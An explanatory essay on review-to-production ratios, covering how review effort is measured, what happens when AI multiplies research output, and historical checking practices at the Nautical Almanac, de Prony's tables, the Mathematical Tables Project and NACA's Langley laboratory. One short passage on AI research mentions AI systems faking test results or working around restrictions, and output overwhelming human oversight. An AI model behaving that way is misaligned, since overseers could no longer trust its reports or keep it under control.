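# Review-to-production ratios in historical research surges and at AI output speeds

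## What is a review-to-production ratio, and how is it counted?

The review-to-production ratio is a research organisation's review effort divided by its production effort, with both counted in people or in hours. A producer is a person or an AI system whose work someone will check. A reviewer is anyone who checks the work before others rely on it, such as a checker in a computing office, a laboratory supervisor, a report editor, a journal referee or an inspector. An organisation with one full-time reviewer for every ten full-time producers has a ratio of 1 to 10.

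The ratio matters most when output grows. To give each piece of work the same scrutiny as before, an organisation then needs more review time, often from people who could otherwise be producing. The ratio is hard to measure, partly because "review" covers several jobs that take very different amounts of time.

### Four kinds of review

Checking a calculation means asking whether the arithmetic, code or derivation is right. The question has a definite answer, so two careful checkers should agree, and sometimes a machine can do the work. Mathematicians use the proof assistant Lean for this, writing a proof as code so that the computer can test every step. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that Lean establishes only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, not that it is the statement the paper was meant to prove. In a case they cite from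 kinetic theory, Lean accepted a statement that was true only because the class of objects it referred to contained nothing but the zero function, and a human reader caught the problem.

A supervisor guides a researcher while the work is still under way, helping to choose the problem, noticing wrong turns and deciding whether to go on. Organisations usually describe the burden by the span of control, the number of people who report directly to one supervisor. Supervision also takes the producer's time, because work stops while the supervisor looks at it. Gusev and Bernal Neira had this problem with their earlier research tools, which had them check each result before the AI agents could continue. They concluded that their involvement mostly made the agents stop and wait.

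Editing a report for its readers means checking whether the argument is in a sensible order, whether the wording is clear, and whether anything is missing. An editor can do this well without vouching for any of the results.

A journal referee judges whether a result is true and matters. This is the most open-ended of the four jobs, with no obvious point at which to stop. The referee has to know the field well enough to tell whether the result is correct, whether someone has already found it, and what anyone could do with it. The referees of the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, worked on it for years and could not certify it. A computer check eventually confirmed the proof.

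A well-edited report can contain a false result, and a correct calculation can answer a question that didn't matter, so an organisation learns little from counting its copy editors, supervisors and referees together.

### Why counting heads misleads

Software companies have argued about how to count this ratio for longer than most, because managers like to compare the number of testers with the number of programmers. Kaner, Hendrickson and Smith-Brock (2001), in *Managing the Proportion of Testers to (Other) Developers*, reported on a meeting of experienced test managers who had found that they all counted differently. In one of their examples, a project has ten programmers and one tester. For the first four months, the programmers spend 60% of their time checking requirements, designs and code for defects, and 40% writing code. The ratio of testers to programmers is 1 to 10 by headcount,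 but the ratio of time spent checking to time spent coding is 7 to 4, because the programmers do as much checking as six full-time people and the tester adds a seventh.

The count also depends on the period and on who belongs to the team. If ten programmers work for six months and ten testers join for the last two, the ratio of programmers to testers is 10 to 10 by heads and 60 to 20 by months of work. Kaner and colleagues describe another case, involving consultants, contractors, technicians and an outside laboratory, in which they thought different companies would count anything from 1-to-10 to 10-to-1. A higher ratio of testers to programmers did not reliably mean better work either. On one project with about three times as many testers as programmers, the programmers were short of time and left their mistakes for the testers to find, and the number of new bugs rose sharply.

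The problem is worse in research, because most reviewers are also producers. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) surveyed engineers who write software for scientists and found that 84% of them spent up to five hours a week reviewing code. Few of them would be listed as reviewers on a staff list. The work is also unevenly spread. *PRINCIPIA* (2020), a proposal for a decentralised system of peer review, cites a finding that 10% of reviewers write half of all reviews, so a longer list of reviewers may not mean much more reviewing.

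Automatic checks also distort the count, because they do work that staff lists don't record. Microsoft's *Test to developer ratios*, written from a tester's point of view, describes two teams. On one, 20 developers write good tests and run analysis tools diligently, and two testers are enough. The other has eleven testers, but its developers hand over code as soon as it compiles, and the author still expects the software to be bad. Counting automatic work as human work creates the opposite error. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined a software company's records and found that bots accounted for about 38% of the review entries. They had to separate these out before they could measure the human reviewers' work.

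The length of a review can also range from minutes to weeks. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, a proposal for reforming conference review, allow a reader six minutes to place a paper's short summary in a ranking and two hours for a full review. A referee's working time also differs from the time an author waits. *Do conspicuous manuscripts experience shorter time in the duration of peer review?* (2021) cites estimates that a review may need only about five hours of work, but that the median reviewer takes 16.4 days to return one. More reviewers will shorten that wait only if the cause is a shortage of reviewing hours. If the manuscript is sitting in someone's inbox, reminders may help more.

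### Hours, coverage, depth and load

Counting in hours removes much of this trouble. Four quantities then describe a review system fairly well:

- Hours of review per output: total review time divided by the number of outputs, including those that nobody reviewed.
- Review coverage: the share of outputs that get any review at all.
- Review depth: the expert time and scrutiny given to each output that is reviewed.
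- Reviewer load: the number of outputs each reviewer handles in a given period.

A group can keep coverage at 100% by cutting depth, and its reports to management will look the same. He and colleagues therefore measured both. They defined coverage as the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a body of software) that had at least one human review. They then separated reviews that included a written comment from silent approvals, which had none. This is a rough guide to depth, since a careful reader sometimes has nothing to add, but it is better than treating every approval alike.

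Hours are also an imperfect measure of depth. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), an economic model of peer review, distinguishes the intensity of scrutiny from the reviewer time it requires. A broad project may take more hours than a narrow one even when the reviewer examines it less closely. If review is counted in hours, eight hours spent on a ten-page proof count the same as eight hours spent on the design of a large system.

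The basic formula for the work required is:

hours needed = outputs × reviewers per output × hours per review

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 30,709 submissions in 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues count three reviewers per paper and two hours per review, or six hours per submission. They estimate the total at about 184,000 hours, or 92 years of one researcher's working time.

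The two hours are an assumption about how long a proper review takes, and the total depends heavily on it. *Lowering the Cost of Diamond Open Access Journals* (2025) cites a survey of academics in several disciplines who spent a median of five hours and a mean of nine reviewing each article. NeurIPS would need about 461,000 hours at five hours a review and about 829,000 at nine. Journal articles are often longer than conference papers, so the highest figure is probably too high for NeurIPS. But a budget should use the mean rather than the median, because a few very long reviews take up much of the total.

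The number of outputs also depends on how they are defined and counted. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) treats the volume of papers and the value of the knowledge in them as separate things that can grow at different rates. It counts papers on the preprint server arXiv by field, and the same manuscript can appear in more than one field's count. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) defines a research contribution by its purpose and effect, so one contribution may consist of hundreds of separate code changes. A laboratory that switched from counting changes to counting contributions could raise its coverage without reviewing any more work.

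The hours available for review are the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each can spare. A reviewer with their own research to do may have a few hours a week. When the hours needed exceed the hours available, the organisation has a shortfall.

### What happens in a shortfall

In a hypothetical group, ten researchers each write one report a month, and two people spend eight hours each reviewing every report. The group needs 10 × 2 × 8 = 160 hours of review a month, which is about one full-time reviewer. The researchers could review each other's reports, which would take each of them 16 hours a month, or the group could hire two half-time reviewers. The amount of review is the same either way, but the staff list would include no reviewers in the first case and two in the second.

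Suppose the researchers then start using AI systems, and output rises tenfold, to 100 reports a month. The group also increases its reviewing staff by half, which gives it 240 hours of review time a month. Fully reviewing every report would take 1,600 hours, so the group can fully review only 15% of them. A manager who looked only at the staff list would think review had improved, since the group still has ten researchers and now has more reviewing staff.

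The group may hold every report until two people have read it properly. The backlog, meaning the stock of outputs waiting for review, then grows by 85 reports a month. After a year it holds 1,020, which at 15 a month would take more than five and a half years to clear even if the researchers stopped writing. A burst of overtime would help only briefly, because the backlog grows without limit as long as reports arrive faster than the group can review them.

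Or the group may spread its 240 hours over all 100 reports, which results in shallower review. Each reader then has 72 minutes for a report instead of eight hours. This outcome is the easiest to overlook because coverage is still 100%.

The remaining possibility is unreviewed release, in which the group reviews 15 reports and sends out the other 85 unread. This may shift much of the checking to someone else rather than eliminate it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) uses the term "verification debt" for checking that researchers leave undone and pass on to later reviewers. Those reviewers are in a worse position to do it because they cannot realistically retrace every AI-assisted analysis or find every assumption behind a conclusion.

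Most organisations would probably end up with a mixture, often without anyone choosing it. A deadline for reviewers encourages shallower review, and a fixed release date makes it tempting to skip review altogether.

### Why AI research makes the question urgent

When a result took months to produce, that time limited how much reviewers had to read. AI systems weaken that limit. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of AI agents to work on several scientific fields, and within weeks had 53 potential papers and proposed research programmes. They estimated that one person would need about 160 working days to review them all, at three days each. They thought this estimate was more likely to be too low than too high.

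Companies that build AI face the same problem in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but says human code review "has become a new bottleneck". An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Automated review still requires human hours if people have to settle disagreements and check the automated judgments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) concludes that trustworthy evaluation remains harder to scale than research production.

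The pace leaves little time to adjust. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can examine only part of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

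A missed error in this field can also spread further than one in an ordinary report. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in research code or an experiment can pass into the next trained model, where the developer may be unable to detect it and would have to retrain the model to remove it. Researchers who do not closely check their AI systems' output are also less likely to notice when a system has faked a test result or worked around a restriction. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce anything that experts could not understand.

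## How many checkers did large groups of human calculators need?

Until electronic machines took over, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Observatories and governments employed groups of them to produce the tables that sailors, surveyors and engineers relied on. A wrong figure could wreck a ship, so the people in charge planned the checking as carefully as the calculating. The calculations were about as easy to check as any work is, so these groups give a rough idea of how much review an organisation needs when correctness is simple to test.

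### The *Nautical Almanac*

The *Nautical Almanac* was a British annual, first issued for 1767, that helped sailors find their longitude from the position of the Moon. It had twelve pages of figures for each month. With a companion volume of tables, it cut a navigator's calculation at sea from nearly four hours to thirty minutes, according to Romero (2018).

Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, did not have enough staff at Greenwich to calculate the tables, so he paid people around Britain to do it at home. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (Daston, 2017) describes the procedure. Each computer worked from written instructions and printed forms, which broke the calculation into steps and showed which of fourteen books of tables to consult for each step. The computer calculated a whole month, a second person, the "anti-computer", calculated the same month, and a "comparer"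 checked the results.

For a full year, Maskelyne hired four computers, two for each half, and one comparer, according to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards, an 18th-century woman who worked for decades*. That is one checker to four producers by headcount.

The headcount understates the checking because half of the computers' work was a check. The Almanac needed only one calculation of each month, and the second was done so that the comparer could compare the two. If two of the four computers count as checkers, the ratio is three checkers to two producers.

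Pay gives a better idea of the effort. In 1773 a computer earned £6 5s. for each month of tables, or £75 for a year's worth. By about 1809, after steep wartime inflation, a full almanac paid £225 for computing and £250 for comparing. Two sets of calculations and one comparison therefore cost £700. The first calculation accounted for £225 and checking it for the other £475, so the ratio of checking to production was about 2 to 1 in money. The ratio in hours may have been lower, since comparers may have earned more because they were trusted, not because they worked longer. But it was probably at least 1 to 1, because the second calculation took as much work as the first.

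Output grew for a while without changing this ratio, since every extra month of tables needed the same three pieces of work. Mary Edwards, one of the computers, took less than half as long as her colleagues, who according to Romero needed several months to compute eight weeks of tables. By 1793 the Almanac was in print ten years ahead, so the comparing had evidently kept up. The Board of Longitude, the government body that paid for the work, then stopped the computing for more than four years because it had more tables than it needed.

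One of the Almanac's producers could also serve as a checker. When the comparer Malachy Hitchins died in 1809, Edwards compared six months of each almanac and kept computing the other six until Maskelyne found a permanent replacement.

The check depended on the two computers working independently. If one copied from the other, their sheets would match and the comparer would pass both. Maskelyne had little means of knowing who had done what in a computer's home. Edwards did nearly all of her husband's computing for about eleven years while the Board paid him for it. She was good at the work, so this probably did no harm, but a less scrupulous household could have hidden something worse.

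Two honest computers could also make the same mistake. They followed the same instructions and looked up values in the same books, so a misprint could mislead both. Edwards also helped to teach new computers, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *How did astronomers including Nevil Maskelyne, fifth Astronomer Royal, help solve the longitude problem?*, and pupils may pick up a teacher's bad habits. A second calculation does little to catch mistakes that people tend to share, which are called correlated errors.

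The system also seems to have depended on its manager. *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) says the work appears to have suffered after Maskelyne died in 1811. Critics and satirists later attacked the Almanac's accuracy. In 1831 a new superintendent, W. S. Stratford, set up a central office to replace the arrangement of scattered home workers. The preface to *A Personal History of H.M. Nautical Almanac Office* (Sadler, 2008) calls the earlier arrangement "rather unsatisfactory".

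### De Prony's logarithms

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony took on a much larger calculation. Revolutionary France was adopting the metric system and wanted to divide the right angle decimally, so it needed new trigonometric tables. De Prony had read Adam Smith's account of the division of labour in a pin factory and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. According to Daston, the job involved about 200,000 logarithms, calculated to at least fourteen decimal places.

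De Prony divided his staff into three tiers. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight "algebraicists" turned the formulas into numerical instructions. Seventy or eighty workers, who knew only elementary arithmetic, then did the additions and subtractions.

The workers could manage this because of the method of differences, which builds a table out of additions. For example, the cubes of the whole numbers are 1, 8, 27, 64 and so on. The gaps between them are 7, 19 and 37, the gaps between those are 12 and 18, and the gap between those is always 6. A worker who has the starting numbers 1, 7, 12 and 6 can produce every later cube without multiplying. Adding 7 to 1 gives 8. Adding 12 to 7 gives 19, and adding 19 to 8 gives 27. For logarithms the final gap is only approximately constant, so the planners had to supply new starting numbers at intervals.

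An error in this method carries forward. If a worker makes one of the second-level gaps too large by 1, the cubes that follow are wrong by 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. This also makes errors easy to detect. The last value in each stretch should match the starting value that the planners have worked out separately for the next one, so a single comparison checks the whole stretch, unless two errors cancel.

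Daston's figures give about one planner for every ten workers. The planners mainly prepared the work, so this is closer to a span of control than to a review-to-production ratio. Historians usually say the office computed the tables twice. If it did, about half of the workers' time went on checking, and the ratio of review hours to production hours was again at least 1 to 1.

The headcount is uncertain. *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (Roegel, 2011) cites a 1795 report that de Prony had 15 computers, who together produced 600 results a day. With seven or eight planners, that would be about one planner to two computers rather than one to ten. The two headcounts may describe different stages of the project.

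Roegel went back to the manuscripts and found the project more complicated than its reputation. Addition and subtraction are simple, but much about how to do them appears to have been left unspecified, and Roegel thinks de Prony probably realised this only when it was too late. Such gaps make checking harder, because two workers who round differently can both follow their instructions and still disagree in the last decimal place, and a comparer then has no rule for deciding between them. The office finished the tables around the middle of 1796 but never printed them, so they never had the many users who find mistakes in a published table.

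A second calculation is a better check if it uses a different method from the first. *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables*, a later commentary on de Prony's work, describes a table whose maker derived the logarithm of each prime number twice, from two different sets of other primes. Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*, shows how this can work for the prime 3,343. Multiplying it by 7 gives 23,401, which is one more than 23,400. Multiplying it by 13 and then by 61 gives 2,650,999, which is one less than 2,651,000. Both round numbers are products of smaller primes with known logarithms, and a short series corrects for the difference of one. The two derivations have little in common, so a slip in one is very unlikely to appear in the other. This method avoids many correlated errors, but it still takes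 about as much work as doing the calculation again.

### Differencing

By 1936 the Almanac's office had replaced duplicate calculation with differencing, according to the Post's *Handling Figures*, a New Zealand newspaper report from that year. Differencing uses the method of differences in reverse. The checker takes a finished table and works out the gaps between successive entries, instead of building the table from the gaps. The position of the Moon or a planet changes smoothly, so the gaps should too, and a wrong entry disturbs them.

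The cubes show how sensitive the test is. In the right-hand column below, a clerk has swapped two digits of 343 and written 334.

| | Correct table | Table with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 343, 512, 729, 1000 | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 334, 512, 729, 1000 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61, 91, 127, 169, 217, 271 | 7, 19, 37, 61, 91, 118, 178, 217, 271 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 42, 48, 54 | 12, 18, 24, 30, 27, 60, 39, 54 |
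| Third differences | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6, −3, 33, −21, 15 |

The wrong value looks plausible in the first row, and the first differences still rise steadily. But the third differences, which should all be 6, are out by −9, 27, −27 and 9, or 9 times −1, 3, −3 and 1. A single wrong entry always produces that pattern in the third differences, so the checker can tell which entry is wrong and that it is 9 too small. In astronomical tables the differences never become exactly constant, so the office kept subtracting until they tended to alternate in sign, and then looked for an unusually large swing.

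Differencing can catch mistakes that repetition misses. *The Post* gives the example of two navigators who get the same wrong answer because they both use a misprinted position of the Sun. Comparing their results doesn't reveal the misprint, but differencing the column in the Almanac shows it at once.

Checking by differences also took much less work than a second calculation, which would have taken as long as the original computing. Doing the subtractions by hand had been laborious, but by 1936 the office had a machine that calculated and printed the differences, and an operator could check several hundred values an hour. The Almanac contained about two million digits. If the average value had seven digits, that makes nearly 290,000 values, and at 300 an hour one operator could have checked them all in under 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. This is a rough estimate, since some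 of the Almanac's contents would not have suited the method.

The office still needed proofreaders to compare all of the nearly 1,000 printed pages with the original calculations. They worked alone because working in pairs, with one person reading aloud, was no faster, and the office thought matching spoken numbers to printed ones was unreliable. More experienced readers then checked a second set of proofs, taken from the metal printing plates.

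### The Mathematical Tables Project

The Mathematical Tables Project began in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed during the Depression. At its peak it had about 450 staff and was the largest computing organisation in the world, according to *Prehistory*, a history by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Few of the computers knew much mathematics. A planning committee led by the mathematician Gertrude Blanch broke each calculation into basic arithmetic and wrote worksheets for it. Most computers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two people did all the division. The computers wrote in black and red pencil because they did not understand negative numbers. A sign on the wall told them to pass a sheet to another group if they had to add a black number to a red one.

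*The Mathematical Tables Project*, an account by the US National Security Agency, says that a separate group then checked the results for errors. The project owned only a few adding machines, which its leaders kept for tasks such as calculating starting values and verifying results. Most of the human computers worked with pencil and paper.

Neither NIST nor the NSA gives the size of the error-checking group or says whether its share of the staff changed as the project grew. The nearest thing to a ratio comes from the four-volume table of natural logarithms that Roegel reconstructed, which lists a technical staff of seven in the first two volumes and ten in the last two. Ten technical staff to 450 people is a ratio of 1 to 45. But many of the 450 were probably working on other tables, and the technical staff did much more than check, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much checking went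 on.

Roegel describes the checks on that table in more detail. The staff calculated the logarithms to 20 decimal places and differenced them, then rounded them to 16 places and differenced them again. They also added up the 20-place values in groups of ten. The last two volumes covered the same numbers as the earlier ones divided by 10,000, so each sum had to be smaller than the matching earlier sum by exactly ten times the logarithm of 10,000. The staff then compared sums of ten with a separate British table, which covered about 80,000 logarithms in about 8,000 comparisons and found no errors in either table. According to the NSA's account, later users found few errors, if any, in the project's publications.

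The project's unusual purpose was to keep people employed rather than to finish quickly, so an extra round of checking did little harm and even helped by giving them more work.

### Why research needs a different kind of checker

These groups' need for checkers depended more on the checking method than on the volume of output. Duplicate calculation took at least an hour of checking for every hour of production, whether the group had five people or several hundred. Differencing by machine took far less. With either method, the groups could manage growth because checking required much the same skills as calculating, or simpler ones. A growing research organisation can't recruit reviewers so easily, because reviewers need years of training and are often its best producers.

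The tests also checked only the arithmetic. If Maskelyne had given his computers a wrong theory of the Moon's motion, careful computers would have agreed on the wrong positions, and the differences would have been smooth. Adding 100 to every cube in the table above makes every entry wrong but leaves the differences unchanged.

The Board of Longitude used a different procedure to judge a method. Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of Nevil Maskelyne* includes reports from 1765 on two proposals for correcting observations of the Moon, one by George Witchell and one by Israel Lyons. Both men were also computers for the first almanacs. Three experts had already given the Board their opinions on an earlier version of Witchell's proposal, but the Board had not reached a decision. It then sent the improved version and Lyons's method out for review, and about seven weeks later it heard reports from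 three experts. The reviewers suggested changes, and two of them, John Howe and Matthew Raper, thought a single table making both corrections would be better than either proposal.

That is three reviewers for two producers, all specialists, and the first round settled nothing. It is a single case, but most research review, except of machine-checked proofs, is more like it than like comparing two columns of figures. A referee deciding whether an experiment measured the right thing, or whether a result is worth building on, can't check the work by computing differences, and a second referee with the same training may make the same mistake.

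## How did research laboratories supervise and edit the work of fast-growing staffs?

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) was the United States government's aeronautical research agency from 1915 until 1958, when it became the core of NASA. Before 1940, it did most of its research at the Langley laboratory in Hampton, Virginia. Engineers around the world valued NACA reports because they rarely found mistakes in them. *Engineer in Charge*, Hansen's (1987) history of Langley, puts the laboratory's staff at 524 in 1939 and more than 3,200 in August 1945. The NACA's careful review system had to cope with this sixfold growth in six years.

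### From the author to the printer

NASA (2023), in an official history of the committee, reprints the procedure for a formal Technical Report as it stood in 1932. Leaving out the typing and drawing, there were seven steps:

1. The author wrote an outline, which the section head and the division chief had to approve.
2. The section head read the rough draft and returned it for revision until both of them were satisfied.
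3. The division chief read a typed copy and marked corrections on it.
4. An "English critic" corrected the grammar and pointed out hazy or badly arranged passages.
5. The division chief appointed an editorial committee of five from the technical staff, including the author, which met to discuss whether the report was clear and technically sound.
6. The section head, the committee's chairman and the division chief approved the final revision.
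7. In Washington, one or more critics read the report, the Publications Committee considered it, and the Executive Committee authorised publication.

Each report therefore had about eight readers: the section head, the division chief, the English critic, the four other members of the editorial committee and at least one critic in Washington. There would be fewer if the section head also sat on the editorial committee. This count excludes the two Washington committees, whose members may not have read every page. Only the English critic was purely an editor. The section head was the author's supervisor, and most of the others worked much like journal referees.

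Langley's engineers took turns reviewing, so the laboratory could have eight people read each report without needing eight reviewers for every producer. If each engineer wrote one report a year and every report needed four colleagues on its committee, each engineer would serve on four committees a year. NASA gives no times for any of the steps, so the hours this took are unknown. In the NACA's later years, a full report might take a year or two from first draft to publication, but much of that time was probably spent waiting.

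Langley's earlier growth did not obviously reduce this review. Its staff rose from 56 in 1922 to 270 in 1932, and NASA's history describes the laboratory's review and editing as more complicated by the end of that period. At headquarters, every report went to a technical subcommittee of outside experts in 1922, but only selected reports did in the later system that Hansen describes. Langley was adding only about 20 people a year, though, and everyone could still know everyone else.

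Pearl Young, a physicist at Langley, noticed in the 1920s that its young engineers wrote badly, and in 1929 she became its first chief technical editor. According to NASA's *Pearl I. Young*, after the engineers' panel had finished with a draft, her staff checked its consistency, logic and wording in detail. This often frustrated engineers who wanted their work in print, as well as the companies and military officers waiting for answers. Young argued that the quality of a report mattered more than how soon it appeared.

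When Young moved to the NACA's new engine laboratory in Cleveland in January 1943, she left eight editors at Langley. NASA gives no figure for any other year, so it isn't possible to say whether the number of editors kept up with the number of authors.

### How the rules worked in practice

The system was less strict in practice than its formal procedures suggested. Hansen describes editorial committees of three or four people. Their chairmen could not formally reject a report, although a chairman with enough prestige could in effect stop one. How closely authors followed the committee's advice depended on their own inclinations and the chairman's. Committees rarely met twice, so most members never found out whether the author had dealt with their objections.

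After 1941 Langley also sent drafts to its sister laboratories in California and Ohio. This gave each report more reviewers but may not have made the review much more thorough. The comments usually arrived weeks after the editorial committee had met, and one Langley veteran recalled that they were easy to dismiss politely.

The distinction between reviewers and producers was not always clear. One section head put his name on most of his group's reports, apparently because he thought that reading them and offering routine suggestions made him an author.

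The strictness came largely from George Lewis, who directed the NACA's research until 1947. He held back results until he was sure of them. One former colleague thought he was afraid of being caught in a mistake, while another thought he was insisting on technical integrity. He also had a political reason for caution, since the committee relied on the reputation of its papers to support its public positions. His caution delayed some useful results.

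### What wartime growth did to the pool of reviewers

Just before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Langley had fewer than 1,000 employees. Fewer than 300 of them were professionals, a group that included engineers and scientists. By August 1945 it had more than 800 professionals, so at least 500 of them had been there for less than four years.

A committee system can keep up with a growing staff if every newcomer can review as well as write. If each engineer writes one report a year and four colleagues review each report, everyone serves on four committees a year, whether the laboratory has 100 engineers or 800. But if only the 300 most experienced engineers can judge a report properly, they must fill all 3,200 committee places for 800 reports, or nearly 11 each. The laboratory also needs these engineers as section heads. The numbers are only illustrative, because Hansen doesn't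 say how many reports each engineer wrote or who sat on the committees.

The number of reports probably didn't rise as fast as the staff. A man who worked at Langley before, during and after the war told Hansen that report quality and yearly output per person had both declined. He blamed lower hiring standards and the amount of routine testing of military aircraft, which gave weaker engineers undemanding work. Lower output per person would have left reviewers with fewer reports to read than the size of the staff suggests, but worse drafts would have taken longer to correct. This is one person's recollection, and he didn't say that review had become less careful.

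At Langley, groups of women computers, one of them made up entirely of Black women, also took over most of the slide-rule work and curve plotting that engineers had done before the war. This gave the engineers more time, which they could have spent on reviewing or on producing more.

Growth was even faster in some parts of the NACA's engine research. According to Dawson's *Engines and Innovation* (1991), Ben Pinkel had a staff of three when he became head of a section in 1938, and four years later he had more than 150. He could no longer supervise everyone as closely himself, but Dawson does not say how many section heads Pinkel had under him by then, so these figures don't give the ratio of supervisors to researchers.

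At the Cleveland laboratory, where Pinkel's group moved, new graduates far outnumbered experienced engineers. Senior staff tried to make up for this by teaching. Every Wednesday at five o'clock the researchers met for a lecture on engine research, and the newcomers had to take part in the discussion afterwards. A lecture takes the same amount of a senior engineer's time whether 10 people attend or 100, so it is an efficient way to pass on experience. The lectures may have prevented some mistakes, but they couldn't replace checking drafts for errors.

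Edward Sharp, the laboratory's manager, had a law degree and no engineering training, and he left technical questions to the engineers. One engineer remembered this as an advantage, because Sharp got them the money and equipment they needed and otherwise left them alone. Counting Sharp among the supervisors would overstate the amount of technical review.

Some problems needed an outside reviewer. When the NACA was designing a refrigerated wind tunnel for Cleveland, its engineers, who knew more about airflow than about heat, proposed to cool the air with streamlined tubes. Willis Carrier, whose company would build the refrigeration plant, told Lewis over lunch that the people testing the tubes did not understand the problem and that he should have consulted heat-transfer experts. Carrier was not neutral, since he wanted the NACA to accept his own design, but the NACA did accept it and the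 tunnel worked. A larger editorial committee of aerodynamicists might never have raised his objection.

### The fast reports

In wartime, the armed services and aircraft manufacturers could not wait a year or more for results, so the NACA issued several new series of reports, all secret to some degree and meant to come out quickly. Advance Reports contained results that would have gone into ordinary technical publications before the war. Bulletins were progress reports, usually of one to six pages. Memorandum Reports mostly dealt with a particular aircraft or engine.

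After the war the NACA went back through these papers and published those of lasting interest. NASA's figures show how much this varied from one series to another:

| Wartime series | Reports issued | Later published in a bound series |
|---|---|---|
| Advance Confidential and Advance Restricted Reports | 675 | 569 (84%) |
| Confidential and Restricted Bulletins | 220 | 161 (73%) |
| Memorandum Reports | 751 | 322 (43%) |
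| Confidential Memorandum Reports | 980 | 114 (12%) |

The percentages don't measure quality, because a sound report on one model of aircraft might be of no use by 1946, and some reports had to stay secret. But 1,460 of the 2,626 reports never reached the wide readership of an ordinary NACA report. The NACA made only ten copies of each Confidential Memorandum Report, for its own staff and the armed services. As with de Prony's unprinted logarithms, few users could notice an error that the reviewers had missed.

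The NACA kept issuing fast reports after the war. In 1946 it replaced the wartime series with the Research Memorandum, which could be published in weeks. By the time the agency closed, it had issued 6,163 of these, compared with 4,410 Technical Notes, its middle rank of publication, and 1,392 Technical Reports. It had also stopped preparing Technical Reports from scratch. Instead, a committee at headquarters chose the best of each year's Technical Notes to republish as Technical Reports.

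The NACA saved time on Research Memorandums by speeding up the editing, illustrating and printing. NASA's history does not give the number of engineers who checked each memorandum before release, so we can't calculate how far the review-to-production ratio fell, or whether technical review fell at all relative to production. Headquarters may even have begun checking formal reports more strictly. In 1950 its staff had to look up every reference in a report and correct the citations before approving it.

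### Span of control

Organisations usually deal with growth by adding levels of management. If every supervisor, including the director, has six people under them, a director and six section heads can run a laboratory of 36 researchers. A third level of supervisors allows 216 researchers, and a fourth allows 1,296. These laboratories have 7, 43 and 259 supervisors respectively, or about one for every five researchers. Each supervisor still has six people, so each researcher gets as much of a supervisor's attention as before.

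If each researcher writes one report a year and the director has time to read 50, the director can read every report in the smallest laboratory, 23% in the middle one and 4% in the largest. The director relies on other people's summaries for the rest, and will probably never find out if those people misjudge a result.

Langley's organisation charts provide a real example, and Hansen gives the number of units for 1923 and 1956. The last two rows of the table are calculated from his figures, assuming that each unit had one head and every employee belonged to a section.

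| | 1923 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | about 60 | 3,300 |
| Divisions | 5 | 19 |
| Branches | none | 50 |
| Sections | 17 | 100 |
| Employees per section | about 4 | 33 |
| Employees per supervisory post | about 3 | about 19 |

If every supervisor had six direct reports, growth on this scale would have required about two more levels of management. Langley added only one level, the branches, and let the sections become much larger, so the number of supervisory posts grew more slowly than the staff.

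This ratio compares posts with employees, not review with production, and it probably exaggerates the change. Langley had many supervisors for its size in 1923, but one of its 17 sections was the lunch room, headed by a chef, and most heads of research sections must have done research of their own. The sections of 1956 may also have had deputies and senior engineers who supervised others but did not appear on the chart.

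The NACA's governing committee hardly grew. It had 12 members at first, 15 from 1929 and 17 from 1948, according to NACA's *Forty-second Annual Report of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics* (1958). By 1956 its 17 members were responsible for a staff of 7,900. They were unpaid, and many had demanding jobs elsewhere. A wartime government directory, reproduced in ibiblio's *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics*, lists 15 members in charge of three laboratories. One member was General Henry Arnold, who was also running the Army Air Forces.

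The NACA relied on outside experts for some of its review. In 1956 it had 28 technical committees and subcommittees with nearly 500 members, or about one member for every 16 employees. The committees reviewed research in progress and recommended new projects. Their members were unpaid and had their own careers, so the size of the committees is a poor guide to how many hours of review the NACA got from them.

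Lewis tried for years to keep personal control of Langley's research. NASA's historian concluded that Lewis had less and less success, based on following one long investigation of airflow over wings. Each investigation was supposed to have an authorisation signed in Washington, but headquarters rarely refused one, and the wording was so broad that engineers could do almost anything under it. Some projects went ahead without authorisation. Langley's managers often tolerated this "bootlegged" work because it sometimes proved as valuable as the official programme.

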